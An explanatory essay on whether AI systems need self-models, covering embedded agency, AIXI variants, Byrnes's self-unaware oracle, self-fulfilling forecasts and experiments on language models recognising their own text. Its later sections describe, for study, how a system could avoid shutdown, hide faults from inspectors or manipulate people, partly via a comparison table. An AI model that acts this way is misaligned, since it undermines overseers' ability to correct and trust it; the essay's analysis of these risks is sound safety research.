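*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is like Alexei, while any AI that runs on a real computer is in Emmy's position.

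Emmy is too small to store a full description of even one possible world, so she cannot rule out complete worlds one by one as AIXI does. Her boundary is also unclear. If another robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, it will make the same decision as she does, so it is not obvious whether she should think of herself as controlling one robot or two.

Knowing herself well can even make it harder for Emmy to choose. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and already knows she will take the $10. To compare the options, she asks what would happen if she took the $5. If she works this out by conditioning, she has to divide by the probability that she takes the $5, which is zero.

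Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. If it can prove that taking the $5 gets it more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If a proof of this statement existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because, in logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. So a proof of the statement exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

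Searching for longer does not help, because a long search caused the problem. Neural networks do not choose actions this way, so the example is a poor guide to how they will fail. But it does show that adding an accurate self-model to a planner can make its decisions worse, which counts against the idea that a system becomes steadily more capable as it learns more about itself.

### Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

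The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make the same hypotheses explain both its observations and its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this version, called joint AIXI. A hypothesis that predicts joint AIXI's actions well gains weight, and so do its predictions about the environment. The box game went wrong in the same way, when the model's choice of box changed its estimate of where the prize was.

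They test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, one that echoes each action, so the agent sees 0 after outputting 0 and 1 after outputting 1. They prove that for some endless sequence of actions, joint AIXI's confidence in the next echo does not converge to 100%, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct echoes shrinks to zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above some fixed positive number.

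This result is limited because no computer program could generate the troublesome sequence, and because Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn well in reasonable environments. They did find a partial fix. Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any environment that involves no chance, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open.

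Self-AIXI keeps the two kinds of prediction apart. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it one set of hypotheses about the environment, whose weighted average they call $\xi$, and another set about its own policy, with average $\zeta$. After history $h$ it chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a),$$

where $Q$ is the total future reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as its self-model $\zeta$ predicts.

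The self-model replaces most of the planning. AIXI would plan the factory's line speed for every hour until the end of the year, allowing for everything that might happen. Self-AIXI looks only for the best speed this hour and assumes it will run the factory for the rest of the year the way its self-model predicts. Each choice is at least as good as the one it would have made out of habit. The self-model learns from these choices and begins to predict further improvements.

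Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. In their experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two. But the proof assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers, and they did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs such a set using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can use the device. The paper adds that nobody has yet shown that another of the proof's conditions, concerning how the agent behaves after unusual histories, holds for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids these assumptions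 by making Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, and shows that this version gets close to the best possible performance.

These disputes are about proofs, and engineers already use the basic idea. Catt and colleagues cite MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search will recommend, which saves some searching. A system can therefore acquire a model of its own actions because planning then takes less computation, even if nobody intended it to know about itself. Such a model may be very narrow. MuZero's network predicts moves in a game and needs no information about the computer it runs on.

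### When one's own actions are evidence

Self-AIXI uses only its actions to update its beliefs about its policy, and only its observations to update its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) argues that Self-AIXI still does not treat itself as part of its environment because it separates these updates. The paper's agents consider whole *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The part that predicts the agent's actions is the self-model, and the part that predicts its observations is the environment model. As with joint AIXI, an action can change the agent's beliefs about both itself and its environment.

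An agent's own choice sometimes reveals something about the world. Suppose an AI plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Whatever the copy does, the AI gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Since the copy runs the same code, it will make the same choice. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same, while one that treats its choice as an intervention ignores this connection and defects.

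This seems to contradict Ortega and colleagues, who count such inferences as delusions, but the two cases differ. The copy's choice really does match the AI's, while the model's coin toss in the box game has nothing to do with the prize. The model goes wrong because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

An accurate self-model would also prevent that mistake. Suppose the model plays many rounds with fresh boxes. At first it gives a 20% chance that its choices always find the prize, as the expert's did, and an 80% chance that they are coin tosses. It then expects a prize with probability $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. When it first finds a frog, it rules out the first hypothesis, and its forecast falls to the correct 0.5.

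This works only if the true account of the model's own behaviour is on its list from the start. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions, including those about themselves, converge on the truth if the agents give some weight to the universe they live in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the list. Changing the list can change the behaviour, and the new behaviour may not be on the list. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity by using reflective oracles and a related construction of their own. Both are idealisations that a real system could at best approximate.

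### A mark is enough for the boundary

A system can avoid self-delusion with far fewer resources by marking which actions are its own and learning not to treat them as evidence about hidden facts. Animals may do something similar. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, and Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

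In a conversation, the marks would separate the words a language model wrote from the words it received. For practical purposes, Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its self-generated twin as two different symbols. This adds to what the model has to learn. With two possible symbols there are 8 different histories of length three, but if each symbol can be either marked or unmarked there are 64. (Whether current language models recognise their own text is something researchers have measured.)

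A system might also learn some of the distinction without marks, by acting. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a small network predicted four input channels, one of which was altered by its own actions. A control network received random noise with similar statistics in place of the effects of its actions. When the experimenters removed the action effects and the noise, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, against 57.2% for the control. This suggests that the first network had partly separated its own contribution from the rest of the signal, though the difference in recovery is only indirect evidence.

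A system needs little self-knowledge to tell its own actions from the rest of the world. AIXI always knows which actions are its own, but it has no model of itself. In the factory, a log column headed "written by this system" could mark the system's own entries. With suitable training, the system would stop mistaking its own guess about a bearing for a technician's finding, but it would learn nothing from the column about its server, its abilities or the manager's power to switch it off.

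## Whether a system with no model of itself could be dangerous

A system with no information about its off switch cannot plan to keep people away from the switch. In 2019 Steven Byrnes based a safety proposal on this idea. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a question-answering system whose world model has no concept of "me". Byrnes changed his mind about much of the proposal within weeks, but the discussion it started helps show which dangers depend on a self-model.

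### An oracle with no "me"

The oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. People would then ask it for a likely story instead of a plan. In Byrnes's example, they ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. The oracle might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy and finds that they work together. People would then combine the therapies themselves.

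Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that an AI project uses that computer, and it can make predictions about the project as it would about anything else. But nothing in its world model identifies the project as itself. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information gives a system a first-person perspective.

To manipulate someone on purpose, a system has to predict how its own output will change what that person does. It needs information about what it is doing (it has just written a 1 into some register) and about what follows (a programmer reads the 1 and acts on it). Byrnes agrees that it would be very hard to remove every consequence of the oracle's output from its data, so he would instead keep the world model strictly separate from any record of how the oracle builds and uses it. The oracle could then see the programmer act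 but could not connect this to its own output, so it could not choose the output for its effects. Byrnes concludes that manipulation, deception and self-preservation would all be impossible.

Byrnes foresaw one complication if the cancer cure made the news. The oracle's world model would then include a famous oracle in Mexico, and a question about Alzheimer's disease might produce a story in which scientists consult it. He would therefore ask how people with no access to AI would find a cure.

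Byrnes also described a failure that needs no self-model. The oracle's story about curing cancer might omit that the treatment starts a deadly plague. He expected people to catch this by asking follow-up questions about side effects, because the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative. This only works if people think of the right questions.

### The replies

One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone could build it. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training for better predictions may produce a self-model that nobody intended. The commenter also saw no way to tell in advance whether a given design would develop one. Byrnes then withdrew one of his examples, an idealised program that searches for the best predictor of the internet's data, because the predictor it finds might be self-aware.

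This objection is strongest when the data include effects of the system's own output. A system that forecasts a factory's production will be more accurate if it learns that the manager adds a shift whenever it forecasts a shortfall. A model that learns only from documents written before it existed has no such effects to predict.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no model of itself and still produced creatures that preserve themselves and gather resources. Financial markets are similar. Byrnes answered by distinguishing trial and error from foresight. A population of bacteria acquires a useful mutation by chance and keeps it, while a person can do something useful the first time because they foresaw the result. Byrnes thinks that only foresight about the real world is unusually dangerous, and that it requires some self-awareness.

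To show that trial and error could be enough, the commenter imagined a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros. It happens to find a security flaw that lets it overwrite other programs' memory. Then it finds that certain network messages bring back more zeros, and it floods the internet with them. Eventually it produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The early steps are believable, and the commenter recalled a real program that won a contest by using up so much memory that its rivals had none. The last step is much less believable, because the program would have to survive every experiment along the way, and people would have plenty of time to notice that the internet had stopped working.

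Selection can also act on whole systems from outside. Suppose ten companies each run a forecasting system, and a few happen to make forecasts that persuade managers to keep them. After some years, most surviving systems will be of this kind, although none contains any information about its own survival. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which worries nobody, but the reply was that cameras do not learn.

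A further comment attributed the danger to how a system chooses its actions. In this account, an agent has a world model with a slot for its own possible actions, and it fills the slot by comparing their predicted results. Adding the sentence "I am running on this computer" to a system's memory would not make it choose this way, and a system that already does is an agent even without that sentence. So a planner needs to represent its own actions, as a chess program does, but it can be dangerous without representing what it is. The commenter also expected that if anyone built a powerful world model, someone would soon build an agent around it, because agents are useful.

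### What Byrnes has written since

Sixteen days later, Byrnes published a replacement, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. It calls the self-unaware design "entirely unnecessary" and warns that the design might produce a worse world model, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. Byrnes now wanted safety to come from the training. Developers would choose the data and their order in advance, stop all learning before anyone asked a question, and let the system do nothing except answer.

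The argument depends on gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. After each wrong prediction, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network would have done better on that prediction. It does not reinforce behavior that makes later data easier to predict. If a network happened to develop such behavior, further training would be as likely to remove it as to keep it.

Within two weeks Byrnes was less confident. *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019) describes asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then training it on articles about whatever it names. Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that judges whole stories by how coherent they are might rate "pyrite" lower because confusing articles would follow, and so choose its answer partly for its consequences. Byrnes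 accepted a commenter's point that this is illogical, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb might do it anyway. He had also come to expect that a capable system with information about its own processing would work out that it was an AI.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes calls his use of the term "self-awareness" his "first and biggest mistake". A computation passes his new test if none of its steps is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside the computation. He imagines a network that has to predict its own internal activity, as if looking in a mirror. It would probably learn some simple patterns in that activity and keep failing to predict others. Even with this partial self-model, it would pass the test as long as it only tried to predict each reflection and never tried to change the next one.

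Byrnes suspected that systems trained on existing data would pass this test, though he called this a low-confidence hunch. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the simplest network that predicts well might be one that plans for outside effects, so training might find it even if such planning is never rewarded.

His recent work is about where a system's abilities come from. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that language models are fairly safe because they learned mostly by imitating human writing, in which kind behaviour rarely hides a plot. Reinforcement learning rewards success however it is achieved, so this protection weakens as a system's abilities depend more on that kind of training. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) adds that only consequentialism, choosing actions for their outcomes, can take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that it makes a system ruthless by default.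 A commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training, which makes it less certain that imitation explains what the models can do.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system can change the world a great deal without any information about itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Their risk was low because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Doctors who trusted the model and treated these patients less aggressively would have put them in danger.

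That prediction would have made itself false. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) examines the opposite case, in which a prediction makes itself true, and argues that automation makes the problem worse. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Companies then build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. A factory owner doesn't have to believe the forecast, only to expect that others will, and the same is true of a depositor in a bank run.

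Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting machine that its makers meant only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* recounts how the machine's answers start to shape events and push the world towards whatever is easier to predict. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, considers a version that does not identify itself with the machine it reads about. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that such a system could still start making self-fulfilling prophecies if it merely believes that very accurate predictors exist.

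A bank shows why accuracy alone is a risky target. Let $p$ be the published probability of a run on the bank. Customers read the forecast, so the true chance of a run depends on it. Suppose the forecast matches the true chance at exactly three values: 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The expected squared error of a matching forecast is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

| Published forecast | Expected squared error | Expected runs at 100 such banks |
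|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 95 |

All three forecasts are calibrated, but 0.05 and 0.95 have less than a fifth of the error of 0.5. If a regulator tried many forecasting systems and kept those with the lowest error, it would discard the ones that published 0.5. Their errors would give it no reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.95, although publishing 0.95 leads to 90 more bank runs.

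Ordinary training on old records does not search for extreme forecasts. If 5% of the banks in the records had runs, training moves the forecast towards 5%. No forecast can change what happened to those banks, which is why Byrnes recommends this kind of training.

The protection weakens if developers keep retraining the system on what happens after it publishes. Suppose a forecast of 0.6 frightens enough customers to cause bank runs 70% of the time. The next version forecasts 0.7, which causes still more runs, and the forecasts climb until they reach 0.95. If the system had started at 0.4, its forecasts could have fallen to 0.05 in the same way. The forecasts end at an extreme even though the training only fits them to the data and never compares the two outcomes.

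Byrnes describes a similar drift in the stock market. People secretly monitor a model's forecasts and buy a stock whenever the model predicts a rise, but do nothing when it predicts a fall. The purchases push prices up, so its forecasts of rises tend to come true and its forecasts of falls often fail. Eventually it stops predicting falls. One of his remedies is to tell the model that people bought the stock because of its forecast. This information about its own influence would make the model more accurate and less likely to distort the market.

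### An experiment on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner changes its own future data to score better. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not.

In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore scores higher in the long run, but the researchers designed the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should defect. Its policy is a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting, so it cannot contain a self-model.

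Ordinary training almost always produced defection, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the learners often cooperated. Each learner's objective still covered only the current round, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had led to higher rewards.

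Another method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any selection. It estimates the value of each move from the rewards the learner received after making it. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −0.5. But a learner tends to repeat its moves, so its cooperation mostly follows cooperation, which earns 0, and its defection mostly follows defection, which earns −0.5. Cooperating can then look at least as good as defecting, and in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This resembles the mistake in the game with the prize and the frog, because the learner's choice carries information about something it cannot see, here its own last move. The learner shaped its future data partly because it could not separate the effect of its current move from the effect of the previous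 one.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed the audience faster and users' interests more. This extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a developer who tested only weak recommenders would have missed the problem.

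Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that if a learner changed its surroundings, another learner got the benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. They had built the feedback between articles and users into the simulation, so the results do not show how strong the effect is in real news feeds. The results do show that changing the training method can completely alter a system's behaviour even when its score still measures the same thing.

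### The case that robust agency needs a self

Some people argue that an agent can't go without a self-model for long, because it can't remain effective in a changing or hostile world unless it maintains a self distinct from its surroundings.

The best argument that a system needs a model of itself concerns opponents. A trader whose rivals predict its orders will lose money, so it has to predict what they expect it to do. *A Case for LLMs as Self-Predictors* argues that intelligent systems may generally come to model themselves because they have to model other agents that are modelling them. But some games allow a simpler defence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks at random can't be outguessed and doesn't need a model of anyone. Random play only breaks even on average, though, so a system that has to exploit its rivals' mistakes has more reason to learn how they see it.

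Another argument is that an agent with a deadline has to decide which calculations to make, and it will decide better if it can estimate how long they take. This is a good reason for it to model its own speed and memory, though a developer could also just set a time limit.

Much of the rest is analogy. A bacterium keeps its internal chemistry steady, the cells of an animal cooperate and kill cancerous neighbours, and a company rewards loyal staff and dismisses others. In each case something maintains itself against disturbance. But a bacterium does this through simple chemical feedback, without a nervous system, so it is better evidence that self-preservation doesn't require a self-model than that it does.

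Organisms also have to maintain themselves because those that fail die, whereas a factory system that fails is restored from a backup by a technician. AI systems that copied themselves and competed for computers would be much more like organisms, since natural selection could act on them directly. For systems that people build and repair, the arguments support several narrow self-models of things like the system's moves, speed and memory, but they don't show that these have to join into a single self.

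### Services in place of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even AI far more capable than people need not be a single agent. He expects it to consist of many services that each perform a task, such as translation. Developing new AI services is also a task, so AI could speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. Some services might be agents, but Drexler does not think progress depends on them.

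If he is right, very rapid progress could occur without a unified self anywhere in the process. A factory could have separate services for scheduling shifts, ordering parts and diagnosing motors, none of which would need information about the whole.

Drexler accepts that this arrangement has "ample risks". People could misuse the services or use them to build a dangerous agent, and he says we need further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging when services are combined. In the factory, the scheduling service might read the stock of parts while the ordering service reads the schedule. A larger order would lead to a busier schedule, and that to a still larger order. The factory would buy more and more parts, although neither service had growth as a goal.

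The main disagreement is about what people will choose to build. Drexler thinks unified agents offer no compelling advantage over services. Byrnes sees an enormous market for AI that can start companies and invent new sciences by itself, and expects developers to keep trying until they succeed. If Byrnes is right about the market, Drexler's services could shorten the final step to a unified agent, because someone could connect capable parts that already existed.

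### Which harms need a self-model

A system needs a self-model to use foresight for self-preservation, concealment or working around its own limits. Selection can produce cruder versions of these behaviors without one.

| Harm | Through foresight, with a self-model | Through selection, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown | The system predicts that switching it off would lower output, and blocks the switch | Managers keep the versions whose forecasts make them seem indispensable |
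| Concealment | The system predicts what an inspector would conclude, and hides the evidence | Training penalises the faults that inspectors see, so the unseen ones remain |
| Working around limits | The system recognises a task it does badly and gets another system to do it | Training rewards certain handovers, and the system repeats them |

The versions in the right-hand column depend on conditions staying similar to those in which the selection took place. A habit that happened to escape the old inspector may be obvious to a new one who checks a different gauge. A system that can predict what the new inspector will look for can adjust before the first visit.

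A system can cause other harms without a self-model. It can burn out motors, fail to mention a plague in its advice, or publish a forecast that causes a bank run. It can also pass on another system's plans. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns about models that predict the output of other AI systems. If a model infers that a manipulative AI probably wrote the document it is continuing, an accurate continuation will be manipulative too.

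A self-model therefore affects how much warning people get more than whether a system can do harm. Trial and error usually leaves a trail of small failures, such as an audience that shifts over hundreds of steps, while a system with foresight can succeed at the first attempt. But if the trial and error takes place during training, in simulations that nobody inspects, the system may already have the harmful habit when people first use it.

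## When language models begin to recognise their own output

Like the oracle that Byrnes imagined, a language model that has only been pretrained has learned from text that its predictions could not change. If a document read "the bearing is fine" and the model predicted "worn" instead of "fine", it still had to predict the next word from "the bearing is fine". Recognising its own writing could not have reduced its errors, because the model wrote none of the text it was trained on.

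Janus's 2022 essay *Simulators* describes such a model as a simulator, which can continue a text in the voice of a smuggler or a politician without favouring either one's goals. The essay points out that the model has no direct incentive to control its prompt, the text it continues, because it never generates text during training. It reads its own words only when people use it to write, adding each word it produces to the prompt and running it again.

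Post-training usually trains only the replies of one character, the Assistant that talks to users, and often selects those replies because people preferred them or they were correct. G. and Lindsey (2026) argue in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model could then start to benefit from recognising its own text. When it reads someone else's writing, it should allow for many possible continuations. When it is writing, it can settle on a plan and make its word choices less random, so that an unlucky word is less likely to derail a long answer. They call this a shift from simulating a character to *enacting* one, which means treating the character's words as actions that affect what the model will read next.

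*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more conservative account, in which the model is still like an author with many characters and post-training refines its idea of one of them, the Assistant. The paper leaves open whether anything outside that character also pursues goals. If nothing does, developers who understood the Assistant would know what the system was trying to achieve.

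### Less uncertainty on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey looked for recognition in a model's *entropy*, which measures how uncertain it is about the next word:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to $v$, a word or part of a word. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is 0 nats when the model is certain of one word and about 0.69 nats when it splits its probability equally between two.

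On its own chat replies, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, about what it would be if the model gave one word a probability of 99.7%. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, similar to a choice between five or six equally likely words.

Chat replies differ from web pages in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Llama then read all the answers as the Assistant's words, as the user's words, and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and lowest of all when they appeared as the Assistant's words. In case Llama simply wrote more predictable prose than the others, the researchers had every model read all the answers, and each was least uncertain on its own.

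G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is 3–4 times lower on its own text, across model families and sizes. But when they compared models of different sizes on the 20 questions, the difference was almost zero at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and grew with each size class, reaching 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The 3–4 times figure therefore probably also reflects differences in role or type of text. Each size class contained only two or three models, too few to draw a precise curve.

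They also tested checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-32B, from different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two replies. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| Last completed stage | Text shown as the Assistant's words | Text shown as the user's words or as plain text |
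|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Essentially no difference | Essentially no difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Less uncertain on its own text | More uncertain on its own text |
| Preference training | Less uncertain on its own text | Less uncertain on its own text |
| Reinforcement learning | Difference widens | Difference widens most |

Recognition was thus tied to the Assistant's role at first and later became general. Surprisingly, it appeared before the model had been trained on its own output, since the supervised and preference stages used text from other sources. G. and Lindsey suggest that one possible reason is that training on the Assistant's replies makes the model more confident in that role, so it writes less surprising words, and reading them makes it more confident still.

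Models already have part of this mechanism before post-training. When the researchers made the pretrained version of Llama favour its most likely words, its uncertainty fell steadily as it wrote. In the post-trained version, they found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest word was. The model's uncertainty about the next word rose when they increased this signal and fell when they reduced it.

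### Whether a model merely finds its own text unsurprising

This mechanism suggests that a model could appear to recognise its own output without any information about who wrote it. A model writes words to which it assigns a high probability, so it will also assign a high probability to its own text when it reads it back. A factory system could then respond in the same way to its own log entries and to those of a technician with a similar style.

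Other apparent signs of self-recognition have weakened under closer examination. Models that grade answers often prefer their own, and some researchers took this as evidence that the models recognise their own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to the graders' uncertainty about which answer was better. Familiarity does not explain all of the remaining preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the outputs that graders found least surprising. The graders still clearly favoured their own code, although the preference almost vanished for answers about health.

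Famous texts are a better test, because a model can find them very predictable without having written them. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. It assigned a probability of 85–88% to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero to having written summaries by people. It also denied writing well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence, even though its entropy on them was very low, so low entropy cannot be its only criterion. However, it was just as confident that it had written summaries that came from the pretrained version of Llama, so it may have been judging whether it *could* have written a text.

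The same study tested what a model counts as its own writing when it plays a character. G. told Llama to play 22 characters, including a pirate, a dragon and a librarian. Each character summarised 30 news articles, and then the characters and the ordinary Assistant judged which summaries they had written. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 30%.

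For characters very unlike the Assistant, the best predictor of a claim was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{character}}(\text{text}).$$

The pirate tends to claim a text if Llama predicts it better as a pirate than as the Assistant. A dragon's summary can easily meet this condition, which may be why the pirate claims so many of them. G. then replaced the Assistant in the formula with each of the other 22 characters. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight characters least like it, and no other character did as well. It was a poor reference for characters close to it, and G. found no equivalent reference for the Assistant itself.

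G. suggests that the model represents other characters by how they differ from the Assistant, which would make the Assistant the one alternative always available for comparison. G. calls this explanation speculative. The evidence comes from a single model. A rule based on these results predicted the claims of characters left out of the analysis only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.47.

G. and Lindsey found a similar mixture. When all five of their models played a pirate, each was still least uncertain on its own text, so recognition carries over from one character to another, as one might expect if it belongs to the model. But Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read the text as the ordinary Assistant, so its recognition is strongest for the character that post-training shaped.

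A further experiment shows that recognition does not depend only on surprise. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its reply. Llama could report that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced the information it had stored while reading the question with what it would have stored if the question had been about haggis. In four of the five topics they tested this way, the probability that Llama reported an insertion fell below 1%, and in the other it fell to 16%. The change worked even when they made it after the reply was finished. It also worked without the part that overlapped with the signals for surprise and entropy. This suggests that Llama compares the reply with the topic it was going to choose, and does so only when it needs to report whether the opening was inserted.

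Newer models have this ability too, but it is unreliable. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' replies and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55–68%, where guessing would give 50%, and never disowned text it had written in that test. When asked only to continue an altered conversation, models almost never mentioned the alteration. Some of their success in detecting inserted text depended on clues such as writing style, whether the task had gone well, and hidden formatting left by the testing software.

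Recognising a text as familiar also differs from naming the model that wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. They were right 10–11% of the time, no better than chance, and at least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. GPT-5 once ruled itself out, mistakenly reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model can therefore predict the words of its own text easily and still fail to identify the text as its own, because it lacks basic facts about itself.

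### The same text in different roles

One way to rule out familiarity is to keep the words the same and change only who appears to have said them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did this with 150 neutral passages, such as a description of a page in a ledger, presenting each as the Assistant's message, the user's message, or a system message, which normally carries a developer's instructions. The model need not have written the passages, so the experiment tests whether it tracks the role the conversation assigns to a text, not whether it recognises its own writing.

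For each layer of the network, Li and colleagues compared the model's internal states for the three versions using

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}.$$

$D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and the other two are the Assistant version's distances from each of them. If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from both, then $R_A = 0.25$. A layer counts as marking the model's own messages if the Assistant version is the most distinct of the three in at least 80% of the test passages. The model counts as marking its own messages if any layer after the first third does so.

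Thirteen of the 25 open models had such a mark. Seven of them could also identify their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for messages in the Assistant's role and at most 7% for the others. The other six models with the mark could not identify their own messages, and the remaining twelve had neither the mark nor this ability.

No model recognised its messages without having the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be

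$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004.$$

This calculation treats the models as independent, although several are closely related, so the editing experiments are more convincing evidence. In six models, Li and colleagues found the eight directions in each layer along which the internal states for the Assistant and user versions of a message differed most. In the Assistant version, they then replaced the values along those directions with those from the user version and left everything else unchanged. The rate of "you" answers fell to at most 7% in every model. After the opposite edit, models began to say that they had written the user's messages, though the size of this effect varied greatly. Editing eight random directions had much less effect. The edited models could still repeat the last number in a passage and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged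 them.

The mark also affects behaviour when nobody asks the model who wrote a message. In a guessing game, one message announces that its writer has chosen a secret number. The model should say "Go ahead" if the Assistant wrote the message and guess if the user did. Giving the user's message the Assistant's mark made gpt-oss-20b act as if it had chosen the number in an extra 56–72% of games, depending on the instructions. Some edits had no effect in some models, but none moved behaviour in the wrong direction.

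A mark like this could help a system avoid self-delusion, but the editing experiments also show how it could fail. If a system attached the mark to someone else's instructions, it could mistake them for its own plan.

### Growth in stages, and differences that size does not predict

The entropy results suggest that recognition increases with model size and develops over several stages of training, which would give developers time to notice it. The results on roles follow a less regular pattern.

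| Model | Parameters | Layers that mark its own message | Says "you" for its own messages after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 13 of 64, all early | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 6 of 64, all early | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 64 of 64 | 96% |
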